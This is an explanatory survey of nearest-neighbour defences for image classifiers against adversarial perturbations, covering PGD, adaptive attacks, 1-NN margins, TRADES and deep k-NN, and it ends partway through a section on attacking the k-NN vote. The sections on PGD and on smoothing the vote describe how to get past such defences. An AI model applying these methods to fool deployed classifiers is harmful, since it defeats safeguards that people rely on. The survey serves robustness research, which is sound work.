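# Defending image classifiers against adversarial perturbations by comparing images with similar ones

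## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of comparing images

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "panda" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the picture that makes the classifier return a wrong label, although the picture looks the same to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep networks in 2013, and a case from Goodfellow and colleagues soon became the standard illustration. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces this case, in which the network GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph as a panda but, after a faint noise pattern is added, labels it a gibbon with high confidence.

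One family of defences relies on the fact that the altered panda image still looks like a panda. A computer can compare the suspect image with other panda photographs before it returns a label. The defence depends on how the computer measures similarity. Near-duplicates, images that look the same to a person, may be far apart by that measure, and an attacker who can cause this can get past the defence.

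### The attacker's problem

To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one brightness value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and colour. Call the original image x, its correct label y and the classifier h. The loss L is a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network; an attacker leaves the network alone and raises the loss by adjusting the image. In the formulation of Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, the attacker looks for

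x* = the image x′ that maximises L(x′, y; h), subject to Δ(x, x′) ≤ ε

where Δ is a distance between images and ε is the largest distance the attacker may use. A high loss makes a wrong label likely, and the attack succeeds if the label does change.

Researchers measure the distance in several ways, and the choice affects which changes count as small. The ℓ∞ size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 size is its straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The normalised ℓ2 size divides that length by the length of the original image, so the same change counts as larger in a dark image than in a bright one. For example, a grey image of four pixels, each with brightness 0.5, has length √(4 × 0.25) = 1.

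| Change to the four pixels | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Normalised ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.03, −0.03, +0.03, −0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| +0.06, 0, 0, 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The two changes are the same size in the ℓ2 norm, but the second is twice as large in the ℓ∞ norm. If every pixel of the original had brightness 0.25, its length would be 0.5 and both normalised sizes would double to 0.12.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes. The usual ℓ∞ limits are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, so each value can change by at most eight or four steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes every value by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

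In *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, Hagai and Weiss (2024) define clean accuracy as the share of unmodified images that receive the correct label, and robust accuracy as the share that keep the correct label under every perturbation within the limit. Experimenters cannot try every perturbation, so unless a mathematical proof covers them all, they run a particular attack and count the images still classified correctly. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper estimate, which a better attack can lower.

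### How projected gradient descent works

Such tests usually use an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). It requires the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, from which the attacker can see whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss.

1. Start at the clean image or at a random point within the permitted distance of it.
2. Compute the gradient.
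3. Move each value by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. If the image now lies outside the permitted distance, pull it back to the closest image inside, and keep all brightness values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2, and try again from other random starting points.

One round turns the image x into Π[x + α · sign(∇L(x, y))], where α is the step size and Π is the pulling-back, or projection. On the four-pixel image, three rounds with a step size of 0.01 and gradient signs +, −, +, − would produce the first perturbation in the table. Real attacks also need few rounds. Dubey and colleagues used ten in their ImageNet experiments.

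A stronger standard test is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, rejected it as a measure because it was too effective, with nearly all models that lacked special training for robustness dropping below 10% accuracy.

### What the attacker knows

PGD as described is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full access to the model and its defence and can compute exact gradients. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial information, such as the training data or the family of networks the model belongs to. A black-box attacker has neither the model nor the defence, but definitions differ on what access the attacker still has. Wiyatno and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit images repeatedly and learn from the model's outputs. Dubey and colleagues ran a black-box test without such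 queries, computing perturbations on ResNet-18 and applying them to ResNet-50. This works because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image that fools one network often fools another.

An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defence being tested. This differs from white-box access, because a tester can know every detail of a defence and still run only an off-the-shelf attack that takes no account of it. Much of the field's history consists of defences that withstood off-the-shelf attacks but failed against adaptive ones. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation, once the leading method, within a year, and Wiyatno and colleagues recount that several defences accepted at a major conference in 2018 were shown to be circumventable shortly after the acceptance decision. The common fault was gradient masking. The defence made the gradient useless for guiding PGD,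 but adversarial examples still existed and other search methods could find them.

Testing a defense with a weak attack can make it look much more robust than it is. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) describes a training method that raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from about 5% to 56%. Under a stronger attack from AutoAttack, the method's accuracy is 16.71%, compared with 15.42% for ordinary training. Accuracy under AutoAttack can also overstate robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists a network with a specially designed activation function at 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under an attack with a more persistent search.

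This mistake is especially easy to make with comparison-based defences. A search for the most similar stored image has no useful gradient, because a slight change to the query (the image submitted for a label) either leaves the result unchanged or switches it to another stored image. PGD against the classifier alone therefore doesn't account for the search, and its failure is little evidence that the defence would withstand an informed attacker, who would steer the query directly towards stored images of the wrong class.

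### Measuring resemblance

Comparing images pixel by pixel is simple but crude, because a slight camera movement changes nearly every pixel value even though the scene is the same. Most of the defences therefore compare features, the numbers that a layer of a neural network produces from an image. These numbers form a vector, a point in what researchers call feature space, and training tends to place images with similar content close together there. Dubey and colleagues, for example, took the output of a layer of ResNet-50, compressed it to 256 numbers per image and measured the straight-line distance between the results.

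The stored images, called the reference database, can range from the labelled training images to 50 billion pictures from the web. A nearest-neighbour search returns the k stored images closest to the query under the chosen distance. The k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN) then gives the query the label most common among them. For very large databases, approximate search methods skip most of the comparisons and still return results within milliseconds.

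There is a geometric reason to expect that comparing an image with similar ones would help against adversarial perturbations. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Choosing those values at random produces static, and practically never a photograph. Photographs vary in far fewer ways, such as when the object turns, the light dims or the camera moves closer. According to the manifold hypothesis, natural images lie on or near a thin surface, called a manifold, within this space. Dubey and colleagues suppose that many adversarial perturbations push an image off this surface, so that no physical process could have produced it. The classifier was not trained on anything like such an image, so its output for it is unreliable.

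Natural images can be pictured as a surface in the space of all possible images, like a sheet of paper hanging in a room. If a point moves slightly off the sheet, the closest points on the sheet show roughly where it came from. A defence could likewise project a perturbed image back onto the surface and classify the result. Nobody has an equation for the surface of natural images, so the defence uses a large collection of real photographs instead and treats the image's nearest neighbours in that collection as the projection.

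The argument has two weak points. First, Dubey and colleagues apply its premise to many perturbations, but not all; an earlier retrieval-based defence used a separate training technique for adversarial examples that stay on the surface. Second, which stored image is "closest" depends on how distance is measured. In pixel space, the perturbed image has hardly moved, but its nearest neighbour may share its colours and layout without showing the same object. In feature space, the neighbours are more meaningful, but the perturbed image may have moved a long way, because the features come from a neural network and adversarial perturbations exploit neural networks. Its neighbours may then show the wrong object, such as gibbons when the image shows a panda.

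### Three uses of resemblance

The most direct way to use similar images is to take the label from them. The system finds the query image's neighbours and either takes their most common label or averages the classifier's outputs for them. It ignores the classifier's output for the query itself, so an attacker has to change which neighbours the system finds.

A system can also keep the network's own label and check it against the neighbours. If the network outputs "gibbon" but the stored images nearest to the query show pandas, the system can withhold the label or pass the image to a person. To get past this check, an attacker must produce both a wrong label and a set of neighbours that supports it. This adds little difficulty unless the label and the neighbours depend on different features.

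Similarity among queries can reveal an attack in progress. A black-box attacker who learns from the model's answers usually has to submit many slightly different versions of one image. Stateful detection stores past queries and flags such near-duplicates. It works without identifying what the image shows, but it requires a similarity measure, a rule that scores how alike two images are, under which the attacker's successive versions still count as similar.

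### Adversarial training, the main rival

The most widely studied defence, adversarial training, exposes the network to adversarial examples while it learns and does not compare images at the time of use. In TRADES, a leading version which Hagai and Weiss describe, each round takes a batch of training images, adds a little random noise to each, and runs a PGD-like search for the nearby image on which the network's output differs most from its output on the original. It then adjusts the network to reduce the sum of the error on the original image and the disagreement between the outputs on the original and perturbed images. The relative weight of these two terms sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. The search in every round makes training slow. On a two-class problem from CIFAR-10, Hagai and Weiss measured a training time about 75 times that of standard training.

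On RobustBench, an ordinarily trained network labels 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under attack at the 8/255 limit. The 2018 method of Madry and colleagues, which established PGD for adversarial training, reaches 44.04% under attack. The leading entry, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy, after training with 300 million additional synthetic images. It still ranked first when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the standings. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering operation to that network, scores higher under AutoAttack, at 75.28%, but falls to 73.10% under an attack that accounts for the filtering. Outside the leaderboard, *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues,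 also reports a higher figure than the leader's, 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy.

For ImageNet, the best entry on the leaderboard in July 2026 had 78.80% clean and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*. It too uses MeanSparse. Its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack alone, so that figure may be slightly too high. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, report 71.54% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, using larger models and more data.

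Some of this progress may come from an unintended similarity between training and test images. Pan, Tang and colleagues ask in *Rethinking RobustBench* whether synthetic training images inflate the scores because their features are so similar to those of the test images. The loss of accuracy on clean images is better established. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related architecture and found an average loss of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

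The protection is also narrow. Hagai and Weiss took a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and attacked it with ℓ2 changes of the corresponding size, √d × 8/255, where d is the number of pixel values. Its robust accuracy fell below 5%. They call these perturbations only slightly different from the ones in training. That somewhat understates the difference, because the ℓ2 limit, about 1.74 here, would let an attacker turn one whole pixel from black to white, which the ℓ∞ limit rules out. But the altered images still look unchanged to a person, and a defence that relies on what the picture resembles should in principle handle both kinds of change without training on either.

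## Nearest-neighbour classification on raw pixels

The simplest defence of this kind is the k-NN classifier with k = 1 (1-NN), which gives a query the label of the closest training image, measured by the ℓ2 distance between their pixel values. For many queries, a short calculation proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label. Adversarial training offers no such proof because its search only approximates the worst perturbation (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*).

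### The margin

Let s be the distance from a correctly labelled query to the nearest training image of its own class, and o the distance to the nearest training image of any other class. The label is correct because s is smaller than o. Now an attacker adds a perturbation of ℓ2 size r. By the triangle inequality, a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route, and two things follow:

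- The perturbed query is at most s + r from the same-class image.
- It is at least o − r from every image of another class. If it were closer to one of them, the route from the original query through the perturbed one to that image would be shorter than o.

The label therefore cannot change as long as s + r < o − r, which is the same as

r < (o − s)/2

If a query image is at distance s = 3 from the nearest image of its own class and o = 7 from the nearest image of any other class, the margin is 2. A perturbation of size 1.9 leaves the query at most 4.9 from its own class and at least 5.1 from any other, so it is still classified correctly. At size 2 both distances could be 5, so correct classification is no longer guaranteed.

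If the attacker starts from an image in the training set, s is 0 and the margin is o/2, or 3.5 in the example. The attacker then has to move the image at least half the distance to the nearest image of another class. Pixel distance therefore works as a defence for near-duplicates of stored images, because the classifier measures similarity with the same distance that limits the attacker's perturbation.

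The same calculation works for a wrong label if s and o are swapped. Brau and colleagues stress that such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, and that a confidently wrong classifier stays wrong throughout the guaranteed region.

The margin can also understate the change an attacker needs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact minimum. The points equally far from a same-class image and an other-class image form a flat boundary. The query's distance from this boundary is (o² − s²)/(2D), where D is the distance between the two stored images. In the example this is 20/D. If the query lies on the straight line between the two images, D is 10 and the distance is 2, as before. If the two images are at right angles as seen from the query, D is about 7.6 and the attacker needs at least 2.6.

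With many stored images, the attacker must bring the query closer to one other-class image than to every same-class image. For each other-class image, the smallest perturbation that does this is the solution to a quadratic programme, a kind of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, there are about 54,000 programmes per query, but sorting and screening them left an average of 2.53 to solve. The corresponding problem for common neural networks is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Over 100 correctly classified MNIST digits, the smallest successful perturbation averaged 1.49. A simpler attack, which moves the query straight towards a nearby image of another class, needed 1.85.

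### What the data must look like

Hagai and Weiss extend the margin from single queries to whole datasets. If images of different classes are always at least d₀ apart, every training image has s = 0 and o ≥ d₀, so no perturbation smaller than d₀/2 can change its label. For new images, they let the number of training images go to infinity. The distance s to the nearest same-class image then shrinks to zero, and the same limit applies.

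An ℓ2 separation of 2ε√d, where d is the number of pixel values, also covers ℓ∞ perturbations of size ε. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this separation is about 3.48. Hagai and Weiss defend the assumption by arguing that if two photographs of different things were closer than this, the image halfway between them would look the same as both. The argument holds only if people overlook every change of ℓ2 size 1.74, half the separation, even when the change is concentrated on a few pixels.

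*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives direct evidence that classes are separated, though in a different norm. The researchers searched four image collections for the closest pairs with different labels. In CIFAR-10, the closest pair of training images was 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, and the closest pair of a test and a training image was 0.220 apart, both well above the attack limit of 0.031. Classes in the other three collections were also separated by more than the attack limit, once the researchers excluded a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. They proved that such separation allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. But an ℓ∞ distance of 0.212 guarantees an ℓ2 distance of only 0.212, far short of 3.48. Their ideal classifier also measures the distance to every possible image of a class, and 1-NN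 matches it only when the training set is infinite.

The assumption of an infinite training set is harder to accept. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, calculated a finite size that would suffice. If some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations of size δ, then 1-NN reaches 99% robust accuracy at δ/2 with 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉^d training images, where d is the number of input values per image and the brackets mean rounding up. For robustness at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, δ is 16/255 and the formula gives 37 × 16^3072 images, a number with about 3,700 digits.

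That figure allows for images anywhere in pixel space. If photographs lie on a surface of much lower dimension, far fewer examples may be enough. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, proved a guarantee for nearest-neighbour classifiers in which the number of samples grows with the dimension of the surface instead of the number of pixels. Nobody knows that dimension for natural photographs with any precision. Prach and Lampert also constructed problems where an accurate classifier is easy to learn but every learning method needs exponentially many examples to be robust.

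### When classes overlap

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, studied images whose label is uncertain, unlike those discussed so far. An example is a carelessly written digit that could be a 1 or a 7. They proved that if k stays fixed while the training set grows, the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label of such an image shrinks towards zero.

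Suppose that 90% of the training images around a query are labelled 1 and 10% are labelled 7. With k = 1, each image labelled 7 is surrounded by a small region in which the classifier predicts 7. Adding training data creates more of these regions, and the nearest one gets closer to the query. A vote among five neighbours makes the regions rarer but doesn't remove them. At any one spot, the chance that at least three of the five neighbours are labelled 7 is about 0.9%. A large training set contains many separate spots within any given distance of the query, and among 350 of them the chance that at least one is classified as 7 is about 95%.

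Ordinary accuracy barely reflects the problem, because a random test image seldom falls into a pocket, while an attacker searches for one. In this example, the accuracy of 1-NN approaches 82%, compared with 90% for the best possible classifier.

Removing the pockets requires the vote to be correct everywhere near the query at once. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri used a bound that holds for all balls in the space simultaneously. In a training set of n images, the number of images labelled 1 in a ball can differ from its expected value by an amount on the order of √(dn log n). The majority's expected lead grows in proportion to k, so it exceeds this chance error when k is a large enough constant multiple of √(dn log n). The k-NN classifier then becomes as robust as the best possible classifier for the data. The proof shows that this k is sufficient, but whether a smaller k would also work is an open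 question.

Such a k is impractical. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, √(dn log n) is about 41,000, so most of the training set would vote on every query. For only 1% of the images to vote, the training set would need about 600 million images, even if the unknown constant were 1.

The effect of moderate values of k is harder to judge. For telling 8s from 0s in MNIST, Wang, Liu and colleagues bounded the average smallest perturbation that changes the classification between 2.27 and 2.49 at k = 1, and between 2.18 and 3.79 at k = 9, so using nine neighbours instead of one may improve robustness considerably or not at all.

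### Removing training images

Since a large k is impractical, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri keep k = 1 and clean the training set instead. Their method takes a chosen distance r and works as follows:

1. For each training image, let a group of its nearest neighbours vote. If the vote is close, the image gets no confident label.
2. Mark an image as trustworthy if its own label agrees with its confident label, and if every training image within distance r has that same confident label.
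3. Keep all trustworthy images, and as many of the others as possible, such that no two remaining images with different labels are within r of each other.
4. Run ordinary 1-NN on what remains.

The number of neighbours that vote grows only logarithmically with the size of the training set. With the experimenters' settings and 2,000 training images, about 157 neighbours vote, and more than 95% of their labels must agree.

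If a trustworthy image lies within τ of the query, then s is at most τ and o is more than r − τ, so the margin is at least (r − 2τ)/2. The paper gives the guarantee as r − 2τ, which cannot be right in general. When the query coincides with a trustworthy image, τ is 0 and the paper's guarantee would be r, but the boundary may lie only slightly beyond r/2.

The experiments compared the method with plain 1-NN and with two versions of 1-NN whose training sets also contained adversarial examples. The three tasks were Halfmoon, an artificial problem with two-dimensional points; Abalone, predicting a shellfish's age group from seven measurements; and distinguishing MNIST 1s from 7s, with 784 pixel values and 1,000 training images of each digit. On Halfmoon and Abalone, the cleaned training set gave the best accuracy under both white-box attacks at every perturbation size. On MNIST, it was slightly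 worse than the others for small perturbations and better for large ones. The theory predicts this difference between the tasks, since 2,000 points are dense in a plane but very sparse in 784 dimensions.

One of the white-box attacks moves the query straight towards the nearest training point of the other class. Exact calculations on MNIST show that this is not the shortest way across the boundary, so the measured accuracies are upper estimates. An optimal attack could shrink or increase the advantage over plain 1-NN.

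The altered digits show why 1-NN is hard to fool with perturbations designed for another model. The direct (white-box) attack drew a faint horizontal stroke on a 1, making it more like a 7. The black-box attacks, computed on a neural network, instead spread small changes over many pixels and were less effective. Brightening a pixel that is dark in nearly all 1s and 7s moves the image away from both classes, so its nearest neighbour often stays the same. At an ℓ2 size of 3, effective attacks produced digits that were ambiguous even to people.

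### Against adversarial training

Hagai and Weiss compared 1-NN with ordinary networks and three versions of TRADES on 45 two-class problems, one for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10. The first version of TRADES used the recommended settings, the second used the best of 600 combinations of settings for each problem, and the third was trained on both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 adversarial examples. The attacker could make ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 or ℓ2 changes of 1.74.

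| Measure | 1-NN | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Lowest of all methods | Much higher |
| Robust accuracy on training images, ℓ2 | 100% | None above 40% |
| Robust accuracy on training images, ℓ∞ | 100% | None above 80% |
| Robust accuracy on test images, ℓ2 | Above every version of TRADES | Lower |
| Robust accuracy on test images, ℓ∞ | Similar to the best TRADES | Similar for the best TRADES |

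The sum of 1-NN's two robust accuracies on test images was higher than or comparable to that of the best-tuned TRADES in 36 of the 45 problems. 1-NN took about a third of a second to index the training images, while TRADES took more than two hours to train.

The training-image rows favour 1-NN by construction, because it stores those exact images and s is therefore 0. These results are relevant to queries that are near-duplicates of stored images, but they don't measure how 1-NN handles new photographs. They also show a weakness in TRADES, which failed to protect even the images it was trained on.

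The ℓ2 results are an unfair test of the versions of TRADES trained only on ℓ∞ changes. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that in general no single decision boundary is the most robust in every norm. Their example has two classes on concentric spheres. The boundary that best resists ℓ2 changes runs midway between the spheres, while the one that best resists ℓ∞ changes comes very close to the inner sphere at some points, and closer still as the number of dimensions grows. They cite a network trained against ℓ∞ changes whose accuracy fell to 35% under ℓ2 attacks, and argue that it had done exactly what it was trained to do. Other models scored 80% under ℓ2 attacks but only 8% under ℓ∞ attacks.

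This objection does not apply to two comparisons, in which TRADES had been trained on the type of perturbation used in the test. 1-NN roughly matched TRADES under ℓ∞ attacks on test images, and under ℓ2 attacks it did better than the version trained on both norms. The measurements also favour TRADES, because its scores come from an attack that may have missed some adversarial examples. Hagai and Weiss derive 1-NN's robust accuracy from the margin and call the result exact, but for a test image the margin is only a lower bound, so 1-NN's score may be too low. This is reasonable evidence that 1-NN can compete with TRADES on two-class problems with a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, but adversarial training is known to benefit from more data.

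Hagai and Weiss then compared 1-NN with 69 published networks from RobustBench on all ten classes. It beat almost all of them under ℓ2 attacks, and under ℓ∞ attacks on training images. All the networks had trained against ℓ∞ changes only, so the ℓ2 result is open to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's objection. The ℓ∞ result is open to the objection about stored images, because it used training images. Hagai and Weiss don't claim that 1-NN wins under ℓ∞ attacks on test images, which is the comparison that would count most against adversarial training. The ℓ2 limit of 1.74 is also large, about twelve times the 36/255 (0.14) commonly used in work on certified robustness.

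Hagai and Weiss report a similar pattern for 45 pairs of classes from MNIST and 45 from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The MNIST results deserve less weight because their ℓ2 limit was 8.4, nearly three times the size at which Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri found digits becoming ambiguous to people. A good score for 1-NN at that size is also hard to reconcile with the exact calculations. For 8s and 0s, the smallest successful perturbation averaged at most 2.49, so no more than 30% of those digits could have withstood perturbations of size 8.4, and the true share is probably close to zero.

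### The price of a stable distance

Wang, Liu and colleagues measured both sides of the bargain, using an ordinary convolutional network without adversarial training and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.1:

| Images | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-NN | 96.59% | 72.94% |
| MNIST | Network | 98.93% | 18.32% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 76.53% | 21.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 90.64% | 18.15% |

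On digits, 1-NN is much more robust than an undefended network and only slightly less accurate on clean images. On clothing, it loses 14 percentage points of clean accuracy and gains fewer than four in robustness. Wang, Liu and colleagues say its clean error on photographs, such as those in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, is too high for a comparison with networks to make sense. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an image misclassified before the attack already counts as a failure.

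An experiment by Prach and Lampert helps explain why photographs are so much harder. They split CIFAR-10 images into principal components, which are directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. A network given only the first 16 of the 3,072 components, which hold about 72% of the variance, reached about 43% accuracy on test images. A network given only the components after the 512th, which hold about 2% of the variance, reached about 85%.

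Pixel distance weights the components in the wrong proportions for classification. The squared ℓ2 distance between two images is the sum of their squared differences along all the components, and for two randomly chosen images the first 16 account for 72% of it on average. These components mostly describe broad areas of light and colour. The nearest neighbour of a brown horse on grass is quite likely to be another brown shape on a green background, because the faint detail that would distinguish a horse from a deer barely affects the distance.

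This is also why 1-NN is so stable. An attacker can rewrite faint detail within a small limit and so change the answer of a network that relies on it. A classifier that makes little use of this detail is hard to fool in this way, but it also ignores much of the information that identifies the object. An unfamiliar photograph has no close match in the training set, so s is nearly as large as o and the margin, (o − s)/2, is small, or the label is wrong even before an attack. By this rule, a CIFAR-10 image needs an o at least 3.48 greater than its s to withstand an ℓ2 change of 1.74.

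Hagai and Weiss do not recommend 1-NN on pixels for real use. They propose searching for neighbours in a better feature space, which could raise accuracy and, they believe, still guarantee robustness. The margin holds in any space with a proper distance, but in feature space it limits how far the features may move, while the attacker's limit applies to pixels. If the network can turn a pixel change of size r into a feature change of up to L × r, the guarantee in pixels shrinks to (o − s)/(2L). For s = 3 and o = 7, an L of 1,000 would reduce it from 2 to 0.002. Multiplying the corresponding figures for the network's layers gives an upper bound on L, but Brau and colleagues note that for a network trained in the usual way, this product is typically so large that the guarantee is of little use.

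## Deep k-nearest neighbours: checking a network against its training images

The hidden layers of a neural network capture fine detail that pixel distance largely ignores, but they are also more sensitive to small changes in the pixels. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed using these layers to check the network's predictions. Their method, DkNN, finds the training images nearest to the query in every layer and reports how well their labels support the prediction. A perturbation that moves the query to the wrong class in the last layer may still leave it among images of its true class in earlier layers.

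### Scoring the network's label in one layer

An earlier detector, first presented in 2017, uses a single layer. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, keep the network's own label and check it against the 1,000 training images closest to the query in one hidden layer. The score of label c for query q is

s(q, c) = (total weight of the neighbours labelled c) / (total weight of all the neighbours)

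The weights are either all equal or smaller for more distant neighbours. If the score falls below a threshold, the system rejects the label.

The experimenters took 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the network OverFeat classified correctly and used two standard attacks to perturb each one towards a randomly chosen wrong class. With the threshold set so that the detector flagged clean photographs as often as it missed adversarial ones, it was right about 85% of the time. With a much lower threshold, it accepted more than 98% of the clean photographs and still caught over half of the adversarial examples from one attack and over 40% from the other.

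The detector failed mainly when the wrong class looked like the right one. A bikini labelled as a pomegranate scored 0.01, but a jeep labelled as a pickup truck scored 0.11, high enough to pass. Random target classes therefore make the test easier for the detector, since an attacker who only wants a wrong label can choose a similar-looking class.

The detector's accuracy also depended on which layer it used. On Inception-v3, a newer network, it was right 85.0% of the time against an iterative attack with a middle layer, but only 52.8% with the last layer tested, where guessing would give 50%. Carrara and colleagues expected hidden features to be more robust than the final label because attacks target only the label. The attacks they ran did, but an adaptive attacker would target the features too.

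### Neighbours in every layer

DkNN leaves the network's training unchanged and replaces only the last step, in which the network turns its output into a label:

1. Run every training image through the network and store the output of each layer.
2. Run the query through the network. In each layer, find the k training images whose stored outputs are most similar to the query's, as measured by the angle between the vectors.
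3. For each candidate label j, count the neighbours, over all layers together, that have a different label. This count is the nonconformity, α(x, j).
4. Compare the count with those of a calibration set, a group of labelled images kept out of training. For each calibration image, the system has already counted the neighbours that disagree with its true label. The share of calibration images with a count of at least α(x, j) is the p-value of label j.
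5. Return the label with the highest p-value. That p-value is the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose that a network has four layers, that k is 5, and that the ten calibration images have counts of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A photograph of a panda might have these neighbours before and after an attack:

| Layer | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 pandas, 1 gibbon | 4 pandas, 1 gibbon |
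| 2 | 4 pandas, 1 gibbon | 3 pandas, 2 gibbons |
| 3 | 5 pandas | 1 panda, 4 gibbons |
| 4 | 5 pandas | 5 gibbons |

For the clean image, two of the 20 neighbours have a label other than "panda". Five of the ten calibration images have a count of 2 or more, so the p-value of "panda" is 0.5. For "gibbon", the count is 18 and the p-value is 0. The system therefore returns "panda" with a credibility of 0.5.

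For the perturbed image, 8 neighbours have a label other than "gibbon" and 12 have a label other than "panda". Only one calibration image has a count of 8 or more, and none reaches 12, so the system returns "gibbon" with a credibility of 0.1. The attack has changed the label, but the system can reject the prediction because its credibility is low.

A label shared by more neighbours never has a lower p-value. Apart from ties, the system therefore returns the most common label among all the neighbours, and calibration affects only the credibility. Calibration also means that rejecting every prediction with a credibility of 0.1 or less rejects at most about 10% of new clean images, if they come from the same source as the calibration images. This guarantee does not apply to adversarial examples, because an attacker chooses them.

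### Results against attacks on the network

Papernot and McDaniel used 75 neighbours per layer and tested the method on the image collections MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and GTSRB (traffic signs). Accuracy on unperturbed images hardly changed. On MNIST it was 99.1%, compared with 99.2% for the network alone.

They ran three attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel value once, by the full permitted amount, in the direction that raises the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random starting point. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) looks for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a wrong label. The table gives the accuracy on the perturbed images:

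| Images | Attack | Network alone | DkNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | FGSM | 27.1% | 54.9% |
| MNIST | BIM | 0.7% | 16.8% |
| MNIST | CW | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | FGSM | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| SVHN | BIM | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| SVHN | CW | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| GTSRB | FGSM | 12.3% | 22.3% |
| GTSRB | BIM | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| GTSRB | CW | 3.0% | 74.5% |

DkNN recovered most of the correct labels under the CW attack, which was set to stop just past the point where the network's label changes, so most of the neighbours were still in the true class. Under the BIM attack, DkNN still mislabelled more than four in five images.

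Papernot and McDaniel put more weight on credibility. On traffic signs, most adversarial examples had a credibility below 0.5, while the network's confidence in the wrong label was often above 0.9 under the FGSM and BIM attacks. Credibility also dropped for images unlike anything in the training set. When they gave the digit network pictures of letters, the average credibility was 6%, while the network's average confidence was 33%.

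These three attacks took no account of the neighbours. Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, which makes the query's first-layer features match those of a training image from another class. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. They argued that the successful attacks had changed what a person would see, and showed a grid of digits that had become ambiguous or turned into the wrong digit. But the attack was also harder than it had to be, because the label depends only on the neighbours' classes and an attacker doesn't need to match any particular image.

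### A gradient for the vote

In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) attacked the vote itself. Like any nearest-neighbour search, the vote gives PGD no useful gradient. Let η be the distance from the query to its k-th neighbour. A stored image at distance d from the query has one vote if d is at most η and none otherwise. If η is 1.0, a gibbon image at distance 1.2 has no vote, and it still has none if the query moves until the distance is 1.1.

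Sitawarin and Wagner replaced this all-or-nothing rule with a smooth curve, the sigmoid. In their setting, it amounts to giving each stored image a vote of

1 / (1 + e^(4(d − η)))

The gibbon now has 0.31 of a vote at distance 1.2 and 0.40 at distance 1.1, so the attacker can see that the query is moving the right way. Since the features change smoothly with the pixels, the attacker can also compute how each pixel affects the total.

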